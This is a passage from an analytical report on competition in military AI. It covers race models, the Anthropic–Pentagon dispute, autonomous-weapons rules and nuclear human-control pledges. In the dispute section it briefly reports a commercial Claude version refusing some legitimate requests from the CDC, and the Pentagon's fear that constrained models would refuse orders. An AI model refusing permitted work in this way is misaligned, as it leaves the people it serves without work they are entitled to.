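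The researchers illustrate this with the Cold War. At the time of the missile gap (section 8), Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing how few they had. Credible information might have prevented the American build-up. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, a public demonstration to a close rival, prompted the American government to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

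The researchers expect a race to be more decisive when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and less decisive when nobody knows which approach will work. Nuclear scientists, for example, published important results openly while a bomb still seemed remote. If the researchers are right, openness about capabilities is safest early in a technology's development.

Safety warnings can also reveal how capable a developer is. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and began helping others fix the flaws. Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that such an announcement reaches competitors as well as the people who can repair the software. A competitor may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up.

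In Ding's model, the most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. Voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if prevention is a laboratory's only reward for speaking, because it would then risk provoking a rival only if the warning prevented more harm than the rival's haste would cause. Paying laboratories to issue warnings can remove that guarantee. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme soon after Anthropic's announcement, but Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

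### When safety research backfires

Rivals that share ways of making AI safer can end up running more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, shows how this can happen through "risk compensation", as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. Suppose two states avoid a powerful system because it has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and use an older one with a 3 per cent chance. New research cuts the first figure to 8 per cent. If both states then switch to the powerful system, the risk they run rises from 3 to 8 per cent. This problem arises only when states are holding back from the riskiest systems; if they already use them, making those systems safer lowers the risk.

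Risk compensation need not cancel the whole benefit of better safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories. When safety work becomes 25 per cent more productive in the model, the laboratories raise the share of their effort going into research from 50 to 61 per cent. Across the improvements the paper tests, this faster racing offsets between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain, so about two-thirds or more remains.

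*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, proposes a different kind of sharing, in which the leader shares other discoveries if the weaker state agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power. The weaker state can resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, so the deal can work where a promise of money would not be credible. When the rewards of winning are high, however, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

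### Where real states differ from the models

Armstrong and colleagues assumed a race for a single prize, but military AI has no obvious finish line. Ukraine and Russia both have drone guidance, for example, and whichever developed it first did not prevent the other from using it. The assumption fits better if the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would dominate the rest. Without such a prize, countries lose less by coming second and should feel less pressure to skimp on safety.

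They also assumed that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that the race became more dangerous. When a rival's carelessness can cause a disaster anyway, each state benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer.

A third assumption is that every precaution reduces performance. That is plausible for a long delay before release, but preventing a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle makes it both safer and a better weapon. In both of these models, each side also chooses its safety level only once, whereas real governments can respond to each other over many years. *Safety Not Guaranteed* and *The IAEA Solution* are more realistic in this respect because they let rivals choose again as the race goes on. But they too treat each state as one decision-maker, although its generals, legislators and suppliers may disagree about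 how much risk to accept.

The size of the danger also affects whether competitors accept risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 points each, and two unsafe ones earn 68 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 121.6 points and the safe one earns 5.4. But an unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*. If *p* is below about 52 per cent, a developer does better on average by being unsafe, even against a safe rival, so both are unsafe. If *p* is above about 92 per cent, both are safe. In between, each does best by copying the other, as in the stag hunt (section 8).

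Governments with the same goals could therefore behave very differently if they disagree about *p*. A government that thinks the danger is very high has a selfish reason to stop even if it doesn't trust its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues along these lines that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

### "Imperfect alignment" and "any lawful use"

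The clearest official statement that competition justifies more risk is in Hegseth's Department of War memo of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told staff to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". In the memo, he does not estimate either risk or distinguish between an office chatbot and an AI agent that helps to plan strikes, though their failures would have very different consequences.

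The sentence is about how the Pentagon adopts AI, not how much companies test their models before releasing them. But the order to deploy new models within 30 days of release leaves the military little time for its own tests, and the companies' tests may not cover military tasks.

Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Such a clause removes the supplier's power to forbid uses for which it thinks the model is unfit, though it does not make the model less reliable. The limits on use are then set by the law and by the Pentagon's own policies, which the Pentagon can change.

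### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

One supplier, Anthropic, refused. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the dispute separately from the arguments. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Under those terms, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

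In autumn 2025, during talks about Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also thought existing law did not address the surveillance that AI had made possible. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

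Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

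Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk". Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside their military work. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The military was meanwhile using Claude in the war with Iran (section 7). *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the government more often gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

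Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

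In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond and had no sound basis for calling it a risk. The government had dropped its claim that the company could access Claude after delivery. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

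On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation before it. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The worry had a small precedent in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, because it lacked the adjustments Anthropic makes for government users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's training can interfere with legitimate work, but the two limits in dispute were contract terms and could not have shut anything down.

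Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Going into December, the September ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on those systems, but Lin had blocked the wider bans. Despite the dispute, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in August, and the company has shared its findings on encryption with the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon (section 9).

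The government's supporters object to a company having any say over military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a supplier can decline the government's business but cannot expect to have its products built into military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This argument is strong on who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei, but weaker on safety, because an elected government can also deploy a system that is not ready.

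The dispute is only indirect evidence about international racing. Hegseth's memo put the demand in the context of a race, but the government defended the designation on grounds of trust and control over a supplier. The dispute fits the models better as a case of competition between companies. When several suppliers offer similar AI systems, one that insists on a limit can lose the contract without changing what the military does. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That may discourage other companies from insisting on limits, though employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

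### Three of ten posts filled

The Pentagon also has staff who check that it uses AI responsibly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

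Officials told the auditors that the division had not organised meetings because of other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Some of that other work was therefore also about safety. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's memo, so the memo cannot have started the neglect. But the audit shows that the Pentagon was short of people to check its systems just as he ordered it to adopt them faster. Seven more staff would cost the Pentagon very little, so lack of money is not a convincing excuse.

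### Does delay cost lives?

Hegseth's argument for speed has some merit, because people can also die because of delay. Suppose a new system for shooting down drones would save ten soldiers a month, and three more months of tests would cut the chance of a failure that kills 100 people from 20 to 5 per cent. Waiting would lead to 30 deaths and prevent 15 on average, so the Pentagon should not wait. If the failure could kill 1,000 people, waiting would prevent 150 deaths on average, and the Pentagon should clearly wait. These numbers are invented, but the right choice depends on how many people a failure could kill, so one rule for all military AI would be a mistake. The case for speed is strongest for defensive tools in a war that is already under way, where soldiers would notice faults quickly and could report them. It is much weaker for software that plans whole campaigns or runs many weapons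 at once.

The Pentagon also has military reasons for caution. Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows soldiers what a system can do and where it fails. Commanders may leave a system unused if they don't trust it, or lose a battle if they trust it too much. Both sides in the Anthropic case appealed to this kind of reliability, since the Pentagon feared that a model would refuse an order and Anthropic feared that it would carry one out badly. Writers in *PLA Daily* have similar concerns (section 3).

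This interest in reliability makes real armed forces more careful than the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where every precaution puts a team at a disadvantage. But while commanders will quickly notice a drone that crashes or attacks its own side, they have less reason to insist on tests for errors that mainly kill foreign civilians, such as the strike on the school in Minab (section 7).

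## What limits on military AI have the five governments accepted?

At talks in Geneva in 2019, all five governments agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. None of the five has accepted a binding international limit written specifically for military AI. The governments' own rules and stated positions are more detailed, but most do not rule out weapons that choose their targets.

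### What the national rules allow

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on and then letting it select targets, without anyone approving each shot. American officials have argued that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

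Under the 2023 version of the directive, senior officials had to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces received them. Some systems were exempt, such as human-supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden mass attacks. The deputy defence secretary could waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive therefore set a procedure for approving autonomous weapons but did not ban them. It is departmental policy, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

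France rules out fully autonomous weapons. In 2019 Parly, then the armed forces minister, said that France refused to leave life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped human control. In 2021 her ministry's ethics committee said France should give up "fully autonomous" weapons, which it defined as those that could change their own rules of operation and go beyond the mission their commanders had set, without any human assessment of the situation. A "partly autonomous" weapon may identify and attack targets, but only within limits that a commander has set, for example on the task, the area and the time.

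Read literally, the French definition would permit a drone like Russia's V2U (section 4) to choose its targets alone. If commanders sent one to hunt for military vehicles in a marked area for an hour, it would still count as only partly autonomous. The Pentagon would call the same drone an autonomous weapon and, in most cases, require the two reviews.

India's armed forces published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024, with five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These principles are not specific to weapons, and they mostly describe how well software should work rather than which decisions a person must make. India's diplomatic position at the 2025 Geneva talks was that human judgement and oversight of autonomous weapons were essential, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and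 Systems*, a SIPRI study (Saalman, 2026). India's defence minister has also called for the country to develop autonomous weapons.

In 2021, China called at the United Nations for human control of "relevant weapon systems", a phrase that leaves open which systems are relevant. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing, because few commanders would want a weapon they cannot stop. Even the V2U might fall outside the ban, since there is no public evidence that it keeps learning during a flight.

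Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It argues that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. In a 2024 working paper, Russia also said that the Geneva talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

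### The 2023 declaration and the summits

In February 2023 the Biden administration published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration, which was not legally binding, called on states to follow international law and to develop military AI with methods that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Those auditors would work for the government that built the system, and the declaration gave other countries no inspection rights. Grantland and colleagues report that every EU state signed, including France, as did Britain, Japan and South Korea. China, India and Russia did not sign.

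The administration released it in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). By Saalman's count, 58 states signed that summit's "call to action" and 63 endorsed a "blueprint" at the next summit in 2024. She writes that China and India joined neither, although Reuters reported in 2023 that China had signed the call to action.

The third summit, in February 2026, had less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its "Pathways to Action", and the United States and China did not. The American refusal is consistent with the Trump administration's view, set out in its AI Action Plan, that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations. It also shows how little a declaration binds the country that wrote it, since the United States had led this effort three years earlier and changed its position under a new president.

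### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions are not binding, but they record each government's position. In the 2025 text, the Assembly warned of "the risk of an emerging arms race" and stressed the role of people in the use of force. It asked the Geneva talks to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but did not demand that negotiations begin. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called this a "modest approach" in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

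The table shows how the five governments voted and what they have said about new international rules. "For" means that a country was not listed as opposing or abstaining, so it may occasionally have missed the vote. The 2023 votes are from the Assembly's disarmament committee, as reported by Computer Weekly. The others are from the full Assembly, as reported by Human Rights Watch (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

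| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Position on new rules for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | For | Against | Prefers voluntary norms |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Says a legal instrument is needed to define which weapons are acceptable |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Says existing law is enough |
| France | For | For | For | Would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate others |
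| India | Against | Abstained | For | Calls human oversight essential, but has called a binding treaty premature |

The United States and India moved in opposite directions within two years. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution, which passed by 164 votes to 6. The American vote was a notable signal because the text did not even commit the country to negotiate.

A separate 2025 resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia again voting against. It set up informal talks in Geneva on the opportunities and risks. India co-sponsored talks on the subject in June 2026 (section 6), but doing so does not restrict its own weapons.

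### The Geneva talks and the conference of November 2026

The most detailed negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It limits weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was progress, because governments had long disagreed about the definition. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. According to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while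 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

The members' week-long review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate for a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that mainly blamed Russia. Members instead asked a group of government experts "to elaborate by consensus" an agreement in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only at the end whether it will be binding.

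Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but said it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts now have a deadline and a definition to work from. But the United States and Russia kept their vetoes, and the new mandate gives them no reason to change their minds. The delay also gives armed forces two more years to buy these weapons, which supporters of a treaty want to regulate before they become common.

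Russia's argument about existing law has some force. Attacking a school is illegal whether a person or a program picks the target, and the strike on Minab (section 7) suggests that armed forces need to follow existing rules before new ones can help. Most governments at the conference replied that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Those laws require an attacker to judge, for instance, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. They do not specify how long before an attack someone must make that judgement, or how much a drone may do on its own afterwards, but a treaty could.

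Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate without the countries that object. A group of states did this after talks under the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines. France joined the resulting 1997 treaty, but the United States, China, Russia and India did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put moral pressure on the absent powers, but it would not bind the armed forces most likely to use them. Even members may leave when they feel threatened. By late 2025, several countries were planning to withdraw from the mine treaty.

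### Who may decide to use nuclear weapons?

Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covered only that decision, although Grantland and colleagues describe it as an agreement on AI control of autonomous weapons.

The United States had already gone further in its 2022 nuclear posture review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" matters because a leader with full control over a launch could still act on a false warning from a machine. In 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The Biden–Xi statement would not require a human to check such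 warnings.

France made the same promise in a 2022 joint statement with the United States and Britain. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, asked China and Russia to follow. China did so in part six months later, but Russia made no matching pledge at the time. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker, so Russia could claim human control even with a highly automated system.

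India has said the least. Saalman finds that its AI task forces and envoys are reluctant to discuss nuclear uses, "much less commitments". She also notes that China's arms control white paper of November 2025 went back to the phrase "relevant weapon systems" and did not explicitly mention nuclear ones. This made China's position vaguer but did not withdraw Xi's promise. The Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025 that would have confirmed or replaced the US promise of 2022.

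In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with the United States, France and Russia voting against it. UN voting records show that China and India had abstained in committee, where none of the five governments supported it. The American and French votes seem inconsistent with their own promises. They may have opposed the resolution because it covered the whole communications system, parts of which a government might want to automate, and because nuclear powers generally resist instructions from other countries about their arsenals.

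The United States requires "human control" for nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" for conventional ones. Saalman warns that this difference complicates rules for systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The B-52 bomber is one example. An opponent who sees it coming cannot tell which warheads are on board, or which standard applies to the software that helped plan its mission.

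### Could limits slow a race?

These limits concern which decisions people must make. None of them caps a government's AI spending, the number of drones it builds or the capability of its models, so a government could obey them all and still buy AI as fast as it can. But limits could reduce the pressure to hand decisions to AI for the sake of speed, which is part of the security dilemma (section 8).

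Human approval takes up much more of the available response time against some missiles than others. Suppose a person needs ten seconds to approve a response. A cruise missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds, so approval takes 12 per cent of the available time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so approval takes roughly half a per cent. This may help explain why governments have found it easier to promise human control of nuclear launches than of defences against missiles.

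A government will still hesitate to accept a limit if it cannot check that its rivals obey. Missiles are large enough and few enough to count, and New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Software is harder to inspect because someone would have to examine the code, which might show a rival how to deceive the weapon. A software update could make the inspection worthless the next day. A government can also copy a forbidden program to thousands of drones without building anything that a satellite could see.

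Human control is especially hard to inspect because it depends on what people do. A button marked "approve" may formally satisfy a rule, but an officer who has to press it hundreds of times a day may hardly look at the targets. Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggested a partial solution in 2013. Armed forces would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's command, and publish a digital fingerprint of it. If another country later alleged a violation, they would open the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This would make it harder for armed forces to invent a human decision afterwards, but they could still leave an attack out of the records.

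Supporters of limits can reply that many rules of war work without counting weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships and aircraft should behave near one another, including a ban on mock attacks. The agreement didn't limit the size of either navy and needed no inspectors, because each crew could see what the other was doing. In 1925 governments banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries keep stocks of it. Italy and Japan broke the ban in the 1930s, but the main armies in Europe did not use gas against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War, partly because they feared retaliation.

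Similar rules could cover military AI when the other side can see whether they are being followed. Governments could agree to keep uncrewed aircraft a certain distance from one another's ships, or to fit drones with a way to call off an attack. A navy can measure a distance without knowing what software a drone runs. Wreckage can also provide evidence. Ukrainian forces, for example, found V2U drones with no radio link through which anyone could have stopped them. But compliance with a rule that someone must properly consider each target would leave no such evidence. The threat of retaliation is also weaker when the victims are civilians in a country that cannot strike back.
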